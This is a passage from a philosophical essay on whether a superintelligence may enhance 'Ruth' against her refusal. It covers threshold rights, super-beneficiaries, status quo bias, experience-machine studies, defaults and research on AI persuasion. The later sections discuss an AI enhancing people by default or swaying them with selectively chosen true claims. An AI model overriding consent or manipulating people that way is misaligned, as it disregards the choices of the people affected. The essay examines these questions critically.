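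Sixty is more than half of 100, so we should help the thousand before the one. Thirty-five is more than half of 60, so we should help the million before the thousand. But 35 is less than half of 100, so we should help the one before the million, which creates another cycle like Sen's.

A defender can say that what counts as close enough depends on who actually needs help. If all three groups need help and we can help only one, we measure every harm against the largest, ignore the losses of 35 and help the thousand. This gives an answer, but a superintelligence then couldn't draw up one ranking of outcomes in advance and apply it to every choice.

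### Rights that yield above a threshold

Another compromise treats Ruth's refusal as a constraint that can be overridden when enough is at stake. Nozick's discussion of animals in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* shows why this is appealing. He considers whether someone may inflict slight discomfort on a person to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering, and remarks that a constraint may not seem absolute when people could be saved. It is hard to believe that millions should die to spare Ruth a treatment that would make her happier.

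Nozick also gives a reason to dislike thresholds. Suppose someone lends you a tool on condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a set amount. Nozick says it is still a tool, even with regard to the restricted use. By analogy, if Ruth's right can be overridden above a threshold, she is still available for other people's use when the gain is large enough. A moderate can answer that everyone is in the same position, and that being liable to sacrifice in a disaster is very different from being available for any purpose.

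Placing the threshold is more difficult. Suppose it is a million lives. The superintelligence must then leave Ruth alone if enhancing her would save 999,999 people, but may override her refusal if it would save a million. The one extra person seems to settle whether overriding her is permissible, although saving him alone would not come close to justifying it. Moderates usually reply that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between a few grains of sand and a heap. That may be true, but in borderline cases the superintelligence must still either enhance Ruth or leave her alone.

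The superintelligence would also need a rule for counting gains against the threshold. Suppose overriding each of 1,000 refusers would save 1,000 lives. Each case falls below the threshold, but overriding all of them would save a million lives and exceed it. If the superintelligence adds up the gains, it can get around any threshold by grouping enough refusers together. It would be better to divide the total gain by the number of people overridden, which gives 1,000 lives per refuser and leaves all of them protected.

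Uncertain gains raise a similar difficulty. A 10 per cent chance of saving 10 million people has the same expected gain as saving one million for certain. If such gambles count at their expected value, a tiny chance of saving an enormous population could justify overriding Ruth, but if only certain gains count, the exception will almost never apply. A threshold might also encourage blackmail, since someone who wanted Ruth enhanced could threaten to kill a million people unless the superintelligence treated her.

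Moderates can avoid some of these problems by combining the threshold with a limit on aggregation, so that only serious harms to existing people count towards it. A trillion slightly happier evenings would then never justify treating Ruth, and neither would the enormous number of digital people who might one day live on the resources she uses. A plague that threatened millions might still justify it. This seems the most defensible form of the view, though it leaves open where the threshold lies between one life and a million.

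### Posthumans who get more from each resource

So far the people who would gain from overriding Ruth have been ordinary humans, but they could instead be what Nozick called utility monsters, beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose. If a unit of electricity is worth 1 to Ruth and 1,000 to the monster, a utilitarian should give the monster every unit, even if Ruth freezes. Nozick thought this unacceptable and used it as an argument against utilitarianism.

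Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom think digital minds could make the "utility monster" problem real. They consider that name potentially offensive and introduce "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds might surpass us. Some would reduce the resources needed to sustain a life. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so experience many subjective years in one calendar year.

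Digital minds could also surpass humans in how good each moment is. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating matters nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Designers could give digital minds pleasures as good as our worst pains are bad. If wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences, they could create a mind whose only preference, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied. Many readers will doubt that such a mind would be doing extremely well, and some philosophers count only reasonable preferences. But the argument doesn't depend on any one theory of wellbeing, because digital minds could exceed human wellbeing in some way on most of them.

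In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers objects that the paper confuses two ways of outweighing a human. One digital mind might have a stronger claim than Ruth's, or many minds with ordinary claims might together outweigh hers. The ability to reproduce quickly, which comes first on the list of nine, gives digital minds only the second kind of advantage.

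Scanlon's method would protect Ruth from a billion digital minds that each wanted a little of her electricity, but not from a single super-beneficiary with an enormous interest in having it, because that being would have the strongest individual complaint. A threshold that counted only serious harms could also fail to protect her, if going without the electricity would be a terrible loss to the super-beneficiary.

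People who reject utilitarianism may lose resources too. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone a basic income and counts digital minds as equal citizens. As these minds multiply, an equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead aims to do the most good with each payment, it may have to choose between a day of life for a human and a year for a digital mind. In either case, Ruth can no longer afford to live, even though nobody has violated her right to refuse enhancement.

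Super-beneficiaries also weaken the welfare argument for enhancing Ruth by force. Altering a biological brain may be expensive, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes might destroy the person's identity. Building a new digital mind could produce more wellbeing for the same cost. They say that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful. A superintelligence that followed this view might prefer replacing Ruth to enhancing her.

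Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise. A total utilitarian would consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources about 99.99 per cent as good as giving them everything. Humans might find the remaining 0.01 per cent at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything, because digital minds would have made the world so much richer. The agreement would be hard to maintain once one side is far stronger. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing new minds that want to uphold it, but ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it consents. If it is, people who refuse enhancement could be relying for their safety on a kind of interference they reject for themselves.

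### Whether posthumans could matter more

Getting more from a resource is different from mattering more. Suppose Ruth and a posthuman have equally painful headaches, and there is one painkiller, which would help them equally. If the posthuman is only a super-beneficiary, he has no special claim to it, because he would get no more from it than she would. If he is also what Shulman and Bostrom call a "super-patient", a being with superhuman moral status, his pain counts for more than hers and he should have the painkiller.

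The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defends a theory without such differences in status. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that all sentient beings have the same status on this theory, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. We should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose. Posthumans could likewise be owed more than Ruth without mattering more than she does.

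Others think that greater mental capacities can give a being higher moral status. Most people believe that chimpanzees have a lower status than humans because they have lesser capacities, so a being with much greater capacities than ours might rank above us. Allen Buchanan rejects this inference. He thinks that a being is a person if it passes a threshold, roughly the ability to reason about how to act and to answer to others for its conduct. In his view, everyone past that threshold has the same basic status, just as a brilliant mathematician has no stronger right to life than her less gifted brother.

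Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response fails and offers a different answer to the fear that such enhancements would harm unenhanced people. Ordinary humans might become less immune to permissible harm, so others could justifiably do things to them that would be wrong now. But the overall distribution of immunity among all beings need not get worse, since the new beings would have more of it.

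Neither side's case is decisive. Buchanan can point to our firm belief in the equality of persons, but the differences between people are small compared with the difference between Ruth and a posthuman. It also looks suspiciously convenient that humans would have only just reached the top level of status. But it is not obvious that greater capacities always increase status, and *Weak transhumanism* reports an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower it. Douglas's answer may show that creating posthumans needn't make the world less fair, but it doesn't help Ruth if she is one of those who lose immunity, because the gain to others doesn't compensate her any more than the strangers' gain did.

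Higher status would not automatically entitle posthumans to use Ruth. Nozick considers a theory he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It strictly protects people but lets them sacrifice animals whenever the total benefit exceeds the loss. If people always gained far more than the animals lost, they could sacrifice animals almost without limit, and Nozick thinks this would make animals too subordinate. Posthumans might adopt the same theory with humans in the animals' place. Anyone who finds it too harsh on animals has at least as much reason to reject applying it to Ruth, who can understand what the posthumans plan to do and refuse.

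Nicholas Agar would prevent the problem by not creating such beings. He regards them as morally needy, because their needs would take precedence over ours, and argues that we have no obligation to create those needs. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that enhancement might produce beings of higher status but denies that producing them would be wrong, for the reasons in his title. Outweighing Ruth's loss would require adding up gains and losses across different people, which the separateness of persons calls into question. Compensating her is more promising, because she would receive the benefit herself. But the obvious compensation for a lower status would be to raise hers to match, and she has already declined that.

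## Whether refusing enhancement is a mistake about one's own good

A paternalist who overrides Ruth has to believe that she is mistaken about her own good. Her case stipulates that the treatment would be good for her, but in a real case the paternalist would need evidence that the person refusing had misjudged their own interests. Advocates of enhancement often point to status quo bias, as Pearce did with his blissful aliens.

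### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) count a preference for the present state of affairs as status quo bias only when it is irrational. They describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About half the students should therefore have preferred the other gift, but some 90 per cent kept what they had. In another study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had a very reliable supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep their supply and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's. In the second, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep theirs and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

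The reversal test is meant to detect this bias in opposition to enhancement.

1. Someone thinks that raising a certain quantity, such as human intelligence, would make things worse overall.
2. We ask her whether lowering it would make things better.
3. If she says no, she seems committed to thinking that the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it.
4. Very few levels of any quantity are like that, so it would be a coincidence if ours were one of them. She therefore has to explain why it is.
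5. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

In the double reversal test, a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and nearly everyone would want to use it. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they ever were. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, they argue, it should also be good to raise it by the same amount when there was never any poison.

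Both tests are mainly about whether enhancement would be good for a society, but Bostrom and Ord say that the first also works for personal decisions. Ruth would presumably refuse a treatment that made her slightly less intelligent, so she needs to explain why she would also refuse an increase. But because the treatment would raise her intelligence greatly, she doesn't have to claim that her present level is ideal. Suppose her life would go best at an intelligence of 120 on some scale, she is now at 100, and the treatment would take her to 300. She could be right to refuse both a fall to 90 and a jump to 300. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes. The test still gives Ruth a reason to consider a small increase.

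The double test is stronger, but reversal is unattractive in its story because it requires poison. Suppose Ruth could instead take a harmless pill that kept her intelligence where it was as the chemical disappeared. If the rise would be large enough to make her present life seem small to her, she might well take the pill. She would then have given the same answer in both situations, so the charge of inconsistency would fail.

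### Reasons to keep what one has

People can also pass the reversal test by giving a good reason not to change, such as the harm or expense of changing. For example, the United States might be better off with metric units but still be right to keep its own because switching would be so expensive. Bostrom and Ord reply that the costs of cognitive enhancement, such as rewriting school curricula, would come once, while the benefits would be permanent. This is a fair answer for a society, but Ruth's main loss would be her interest in people and activities she now loves, and that loss might be permanent too.

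Risk is another reason to refuse enhancement, though Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected gains. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or humour, so its fears would have been more vivid than its hopes. Still, someone who is already content may reasonably prefer a safe option. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) says he has only ever owned Apple computers and is more than satisfied with them, so he sticks with them although another kind might be better in some ways.

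The third reason is attachment. Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, so keeping them may not have been irrational. They set this explanation aside because they are asking what would be best overall, and a person judging that should not just report what she likes. But what would be good for Ruth depends partly on what she likes.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a broader form of attachment, which favours keeping something valuable even when something of greater value could replace it. A person may value a thing for being that particular thing, or for its special relation to her. Most parents would not exchange their daughter for a slightly kinder and cleverer child, and nobody thinks they are mistaken. Ruth could value her own character and friendships in the same way.

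This defence depends on how much of Ruth the treatment would replace. If she would keep her friends and most of what she cares about, the treatment would be more like restoring a painting than swapping it for a better one, and Cohen's reasons would be weak objections to it. They would be much stronger if the treatment gave her new concerns and friends. Cohen also calls his attitude a bias in favour of what exists, so a large enough gain might still outweigh it.

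Nebel argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. If what is rational for people depends on their own preferences, it is hard to see what is wrong with preferring the present state of affairs. He thinks people might keep this preference even if they knew all the facts, because economists have found it where missing information does not seem to explain it. A superintelligence that followed Ruth's extrapolated volition might therefore find that she still wanted to stay as she is. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also thinks the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

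### Experiments on the experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a machine that would give you whatever experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing that everything was real. He expected most people to refuse it and inferred that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. The machine is not a close parallel to Ruth's treatment, which would leave her in the real world. But experiments that ask people about such a machine help show how often people turn down a happier life only because it is unfamiliar.

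The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in a 2010 study. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologises, and tells you that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine and your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that 24 students received each version. One version told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third told them nothing about their real lives.

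Among students told that they were already in Nozick's machine and that their real lives were in prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. So did 50 per cent of those told their real lives were in Monaco and 46 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives, and these last two groups differed by only one student. If people refuse to enter the machine because they value reality above all, far more of the students should have wanted to leave. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence the usual refusal. The groups were small, however, and leaving the machine also meant losing everyone the students knew, which is a good reason to hesitate.

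In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. The results of his later experiments were more mixed. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), he found that 84 per cent of participants rejected a version close to Nozick's. He then changed the scenario in stages. In the last version, a stranger has already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither option is the status quo.

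| Change to the scenario | Increase in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Fewer irrelevant details | 16 percentage points |
| The choice is for a stranger | 12 percentage points |
| Neither option is the status quo | 12 percentage points |

Together these changes raised the share choosing the machine by 40 percentage points, to a little over half. Some of the original refusals had little to do with reality or familiarity. Nozick's 1974 version let people out every two years to choose new experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 9 per cent of those against plugging in said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

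Only the last 12 points, a fall in refusals from roughly 56 to 44 per cent, come from neutralising the status quo. If that change led nobody to refuse who would otherwise have accepted, status quo bias caused about one in five of the original refusals. The experiment can't identify which ones, because different people answered each version. It also doesn't show that those refusals were mistaken, since a biased person can still reach the right answer.

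People's circumstances also matter. Weijers put a cleaner version of Nozick's question to 140 American online workers, asking what would be best for them, and 42 per cent said they should accept the experience machine. Among another 101, who were told that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, 68 per cent said they should accept. Many of those who chose reality seem to have done so to stay with people they loved. In the first group, people who had felt more depressed that week were also more likely to accept, though Weijers had not yet corrected for testing many such factors. A lonely man who accepts and a happily married woman who refuses could both be right about what is best for them.

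### What people say about brain implants

Most Americans say they would refuse a brain implant to enhance their thinking. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately (*AI and Human Enhancement*, 2022). Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56 per cent thought it would be bad and the rest were unsure. Seventy-eight per cent said they would not want an implant themselves, compared with 66 per cent in a 2016 Pew survey that worded the question differently.

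A majority in the later survey thought such implants would meddle with nature and cross a line, and more religious people were especially likely to think so. Other objections were practical. About six in ten said implants would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, and 53 per cent said the same if no surgery were needed. Ruth's treatment has no medical risk, so some people who refused a chip might accept it, and the figures probably overstate how many would refuse in her position.

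Answers to hypothetical questions can also be unstable. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Later in the survey, 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. Oddly, more people wanted a long life when it came with restrictions. Bostrom suggests that the second question seemed more like a practical choice, and concludes that what people do is better evidence of their values than what they say. This is a reason to discount the surveys but not Ruth's answer, because she refused a treatment she could actually have had.

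### Choices that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a different reason to doubt both answers in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already changed say they love it, but also that nobody can understand what it is like before changing, which makes the decision difficult.

First, the experience is new in kind, which raises Sobel's problem again: Ruth can't know what enhanced life is like until she lives it.

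Second, enhancement changes what Ruth cares about. Suppose she now rates her present life at 60 and enhanced life at 20, while an enhanced Ruth would rate them at 10 and 90. Each prefers the life she has. Adding the scores would favour enhancement by 110 to 70, but only if both women use the same scale, which isn't guaranteed. Even if Ruth could predict both sets of scores perfectly, she still wouldn't know which set to go by.

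Paul's argument weakens Ruth's refusal if she refuses because she is confident that enhanced life would be bad for her. It equally weakens the position of a neighbour who accepts because he is sure he will love it, and of a paternalist who is sure that Ruth is wrong. Ruth could ask people who have had the treatment, and the superintelligence could predict her reactions more accurately than any friend, which would largely remove the first difficulty. The second would remain, because predicting that she will be satisfied by her new values doesn't show that the choice should be based on those values.

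Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. By this standard, Ruth's refusal is reasonable because she doesn't want to find out, and a neighbour who accepts out of curiosity is reasonable too.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, finds it plausible that we can only choose by our present desires and values. These usually include some openness to change. A student can go to university expecting it to alter her tastes, and welcome that. Blackford doubts that such openness fully extends to a change as dramatic as radical enhancement, so he sees reason to proceed gradually. Small steps would give Ruth some experience to judge by, but each could also alter her standards a little. After twenty steps she might approve of a life she would have rejected at the start. She could guard against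 this by writing down beforehand which changes would go too far, and asking someone who had not had the treatment to check for them.

### Being grateful afterwards

A paternalist may answer that Ruth will be grateful later. Later gratitude does sometimes justify interference. A man pulled out of the path of a train is grateful by the standards he already had, because he didn't want to die. But the treatment would change Ruth's standards and make her happier, so her gratitude might be one of its effects.

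If a person is grateful after being enhanced, how strongly her gratitude suggests that the treatment was good for her depends on how likely she would have been to feel grateful if it had harmed her. Suppose the superintelligence initially gives a 50 per cent chance that the treatment would be good for her. If 99 per cent of those it benefits are grateful afterwards, and so are 95 per cent of those it harms, her gratitude raises that chance only to 51 per cent. If only 20 per cent of those it harms were grateful, her gratitude would raise it to 83 per cent. A treatment that makes people content with whatever has happened to them is closer to the first case, so gratitude for it is weak evidence of benefit.

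Changed values don't always make gratitude worthless. A woman may thank a teacher who gave her a love of mathematics she never expected to have. But she acquired it by working through problems and seeing why they were interesting, and she could have lost interest at any point. The superintelligence could get better evidence by separating the effects of the treatment. If it raised a volunteer's intelligence without changing his mood or attachments, and he was still glad, his approval would be stronger evidence. It would be stronger still if he could return to his old state for a month and then choose again. Even so, people who volunteer may differ from people who refuse.

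Ruth's contentment with ordinary life also has causes. She has lived that way since birth, and people often come to like what they have or disparage what they can't get. The superintelligence could fairly say that her present judgement is no more independent of her circumstances than her later one would be. But that makes the two judgements equal in this respect, and a paternalist needs a reason to prefer the later one.

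Research on disability shows that people can badly mispredict their feelings and that later contentment proves little. Bostrom reports that many able-bodied people think life would not be worth living if they became paraplegic, but most people who do become paraplegic find that it is. Healthy people seem to underestimate how far patients adapt. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. Their average was 2.96, above the middle of the scale but clearly below the averages of 3.82 for a control group and 4.00 for 22 lottery winners. Adaptation is often incomplete. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in large German and British surveys over several years and found lasting falls in life satisfaction after the onset of disability.

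Bostrom uses the paraplegia findings to argue that people who live with a condition are usually the best judges of whether life with it is worth living. By the same reasoning, enhanced people would know better than Ruth whether enhanced life is worth living, but she never denied that it is. Suppose a surgeon paralysed a healthy woman against her will, and years later she sincerely said that her life was good and that she would not want a different one. We should believe her about her life, but it would not follow that the surgeon had done her a favour or that she had been wrong to refuse. Likewise, if Ruth approved of her life after being enhanced, her approval could show that it was good without showing that she had been wrong to want to stay unenhanced.

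Errors in predicting feelings could also bias people either for or against enhancement. Bostrom and Ord note that people systematically overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. Ruth may therefore expect to miss her old life for longer than she would. People who look forward to enhancement may likewise overestimate how long a sharper memory would delight them. This second error might not apply to a treatment that raised people's mood directly, because it would change the level to which their mood returns.

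### Bostrom's posthumans and Agar's human scale

If neither bias nor later gratitude can show that Ruth is wrong, a paternalist could argue directly that posthuman life is better. Bostrom does this by considering healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion. He counts someone as posthuman if even one of these far exceeds the present human range.

Bostrom begins with changes inside the human range. You concentrate better, hear more in music and feel more warmth towards those you love. You give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone and write a novel. Later, at 170, you speak a language that can express thoughts no ordinary human could have, and you enjoy new art forms that you helped to invent. He compares us to children who can't see why adults make a fuss about romantic love.

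He also argues that people with greater abilities seem to want further improvement at least as much as others do. A gifted musician often practises harder than someone with no ear for music. If extra ability stays rewarding up to the top of the human range, it would be strange if that stopped just beyond it. But he describes his evidence as anecdotal, and admits in a footnote that talented people may have started with an unusually strong desire for the talent. In that case their enthusiasm wouldn't show what greater ability would be worth to someone without that desire.

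Ruth might also pause at an early detail of the story, in which the improving "you" stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends and finds new friends who discuss more significant things. Bostrom says that this life has improved by any reasonable criteria. Ruth declined enhancement partly because she didn't want to find her present life small, so she could read this as exactly what she feared.

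The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks such fears are sound. Blackford quotes his distinction between moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to within or near the present human range, and radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Agar endorses the first and rejects the second. Genes that let someone run like today's best athletes would be moderate, whereas implants that let her run like a cheetah would be radical. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that a larger improvement can be worth less to us than a smaller one, because much of the value of our activities depends on their human scale. We can imagine making a great runner's effort ourselves, but that is hard to do with a runner who never tires.

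Agar also distinguishes what an ability produces from what it is like to use it. We can often get the products from machines without changing ourselves, especially if a superintelligence exists. If it can discover medicines, Ruth doesn't need a better brain to get them, so the case for enhancing her has to rest on the value of thinking and feeling like a posthuman.

Agar's view is less open to the charge of status quo bias than a refusal of all enhancement, since he thinks some increase would be good. A critic can still ask why the best level should happen to lie so close to the human maximum. Agar answers that human values developed around human abilities. This explains why radical enhancement could be bad by human standards, but posthumans would have their own standards and might rightly think their lives excellent. His argument therefore supports people who want to keep living by human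 values, but gives much less reason to stop anyone who would gladly give them up.

Bostrom doesn't deny that there are people of the first kind. He claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive, some way of becoming posthuman could be good for them. He explicitly allows for exceptions. Someone who accepted his whole argument would still need evidence about Ruth in particular before telling her she had made a mistake.

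## Whether a refusal stays free under defaults, persuasion and competition

A superintelligence that never overrode anyone could still end up with very few refusers. It could enhance everyone who didn't object, persuade people one at a time, or wait while unenhanced workers lost their jobs to enhanced ones. Ruth would keep her right to refuse but find it harder to use.

### What defaults do

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined a state where people were donors only if they signed up, a second imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and a third had to choose with no default. People could change the default with one click. *In the Literature* (2005) reports that 42 per cent agreed to donate under the opt-in rule, 82 per cent under the opt-out rule and 79 per cent when they had to choose.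 The commentary calls this troubling because the form of the question seems to matter more than what people prefer. But the 79 per cent suggests that the opt-out rule came close to what people choose when they have to decide, and that the opt-in rule distorted the result.

Johnson and Goldstein found larger differences between countries. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12 per cent were registered as consenting, compared with 99.98 per cent in Austria, which presumed consent. Information did little to close the gap. The Netherlands, a country of 15.8 million people, sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, and its consent rate did not change.

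Consent on paper does not always lead to donation, because families may object and hospitals may lack the staff or equipment to recover organs. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16 per cent. According to the review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), presumed consent is one factor among many, and governments also need to invest in transplant services. Active consent may lead to donation more often than silence does. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures in which hospitals recovered organs from medically suitable patients 32 to 44 percentage points more often when the patient had registered. Some of that difference may arise because people who register tend to have willing families.

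If the superintelligence enhanced everyone who had not opted out by a set date, no relative or doctor would decide whether the treatment went ahead. The default's effect on the number of people enhanced could therefore be closer to the gap between Germany and Austria than to the 16 per cent.

A default can also determine how much people get, as pensions show. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation among new hires more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. But many of them kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, which few employees had chosen under the old rule. Madrian and Shea warned, in a passage quoted by Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), that in their simulations this inertia could leave workers with lower total savings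 after only a few years than a plan that made them decide.

Madrian and Shea thought that some employees kept the default because they took it as advice. People would have better reason to take a default as advice if a superintelligence set it, since it would know far more than they did. But a person who accepts enhancement because she assumes the superintelligence recommends it has not thought about whether she wants it.

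Researchers disagree about how large such effects usually are. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a way of changing how a choice is presented without removing options or adding significant cost. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found a moderate average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that journals publish successful trials more readily than failures. After correcting for this, they put the average at 0.04, close to nothing. Both averages mix defaults with reminders, labels and other nudges, and Maier's group accepted that some nudges might work even if the average one does not. The dispute is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the power of defaults, but a weaker reason to doubt that automatic enrolment changes what people end up with.

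### Iodised salt

Something close to default cognitive enhancement has already happened. American manufacturers began adding iodine to table salt in 1924 to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. Iodine deficiency in the womb also impairs brain development. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil used military records to compare people born before and after the change, in areas with little natural iodine and areas with plenty. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. That gain alone would have raised the national average by almost 4 points.

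Correcting a deficiency is arguably medicine rather than enhancement, but few people who bought iodised salt were thinking about intelligence. Anyone who objected could buy plain salt from the same shelf, and the two were labelled, unlike the covert programmes that Crutchfield defends. The default also did harm. Feyrer, Politi and Weil found that deaths from thyroid disease rose after iodised salt spread, mostly among older people in places that had lacked iodine. A default that is good for most people can be dangerous for a minority who do not know they should opt out.

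### For and against an opt-out rule

The best argument for an opt-out rule is that every policy needs some rule for people who do nothing. If most people want the treatment but never get round to asking for it, an opt-in rule leaves them untreated.

Suppose that 600,000 people in a population of a million would choose the treatment if they thought about it and 400,000 would not. Suppose also that half of the people whom the default doesn't suit change it. An opt-in rule would then leave 300,000 people without a treatment they would have wanted, while an opt-out rule would give 200,000 people one they would have declined. The opt-out rule leads to fewer mistakes, but they are harder to undo. If an unwanted enhancement is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed one, the opt-in rule does better.

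Most people may instead prefer to stay unenhanced. In the Pew survey, 78 per cent of Americans said they would not want a brain chip. With that split, the opt-in rule would fail 110,000 people and the opt-out rule 390,000. An opt-out rule suits organ donation because most people favour donating. The same reasoning counts against making enhancement the default wherever most people would decline it.

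A superintelligence could avoid the problem by asking everybody. Governments rely on defaults partly because getting an answer from every citizen is expensive, but a superintelligence could hold a million conversations in an afternoon. Some people would still have no answer. When Virginia required people to say whether they would donate their organs, about 24 per cent of the first million said they were undecided. The superintelligence could leave such people as they were and ask again later, which would only delay enhancement for those who eventually chose it.

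Ruth has already refused, so a default should not affect her unless the superintelligence requires a new refusal for each version of the treatment. If it released an upgrade every month and enhanced everyone who had not declined it, Ruth would be enhanced the first time she forgot to return a form. An opt-out rule is fair to her only if one refusal lasts until she withdraws it.

### Persuasion by an abler mind

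AI systems can already out-argue skilled people in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

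| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies, researched them for about eight hours on paid time and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This improved their results by about 1 point, too little to rule out chance. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

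The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

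The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

These results show how current systems can change the opinions of paid strangers about public policy, so they don't establish that an AI could talk Ruth out of a settled view about her own life. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and Ruth knows a great deal about her own life, but a superintelligence would also know a great deal about her.

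### When persuasion stops respecting a choice

The superintelligence can presumably respect Ruth and still talk to her about her decision. A friend who knew something important about it and never told her would be treating her badly. But it is hard to explain how persuasion can go wrong without threats or lies.

One sign is that the method would work just as well for a bad conclusion. People in the experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A benevolent superintelligence would presumably tell Ruth only the truth, but it could still pick 37 true statements that favour the treatment and none that count against it. If it could have talked her into the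 opposite decision with 37 different true statements, the outcome depended on which side it took and hardly at all on her judgement.

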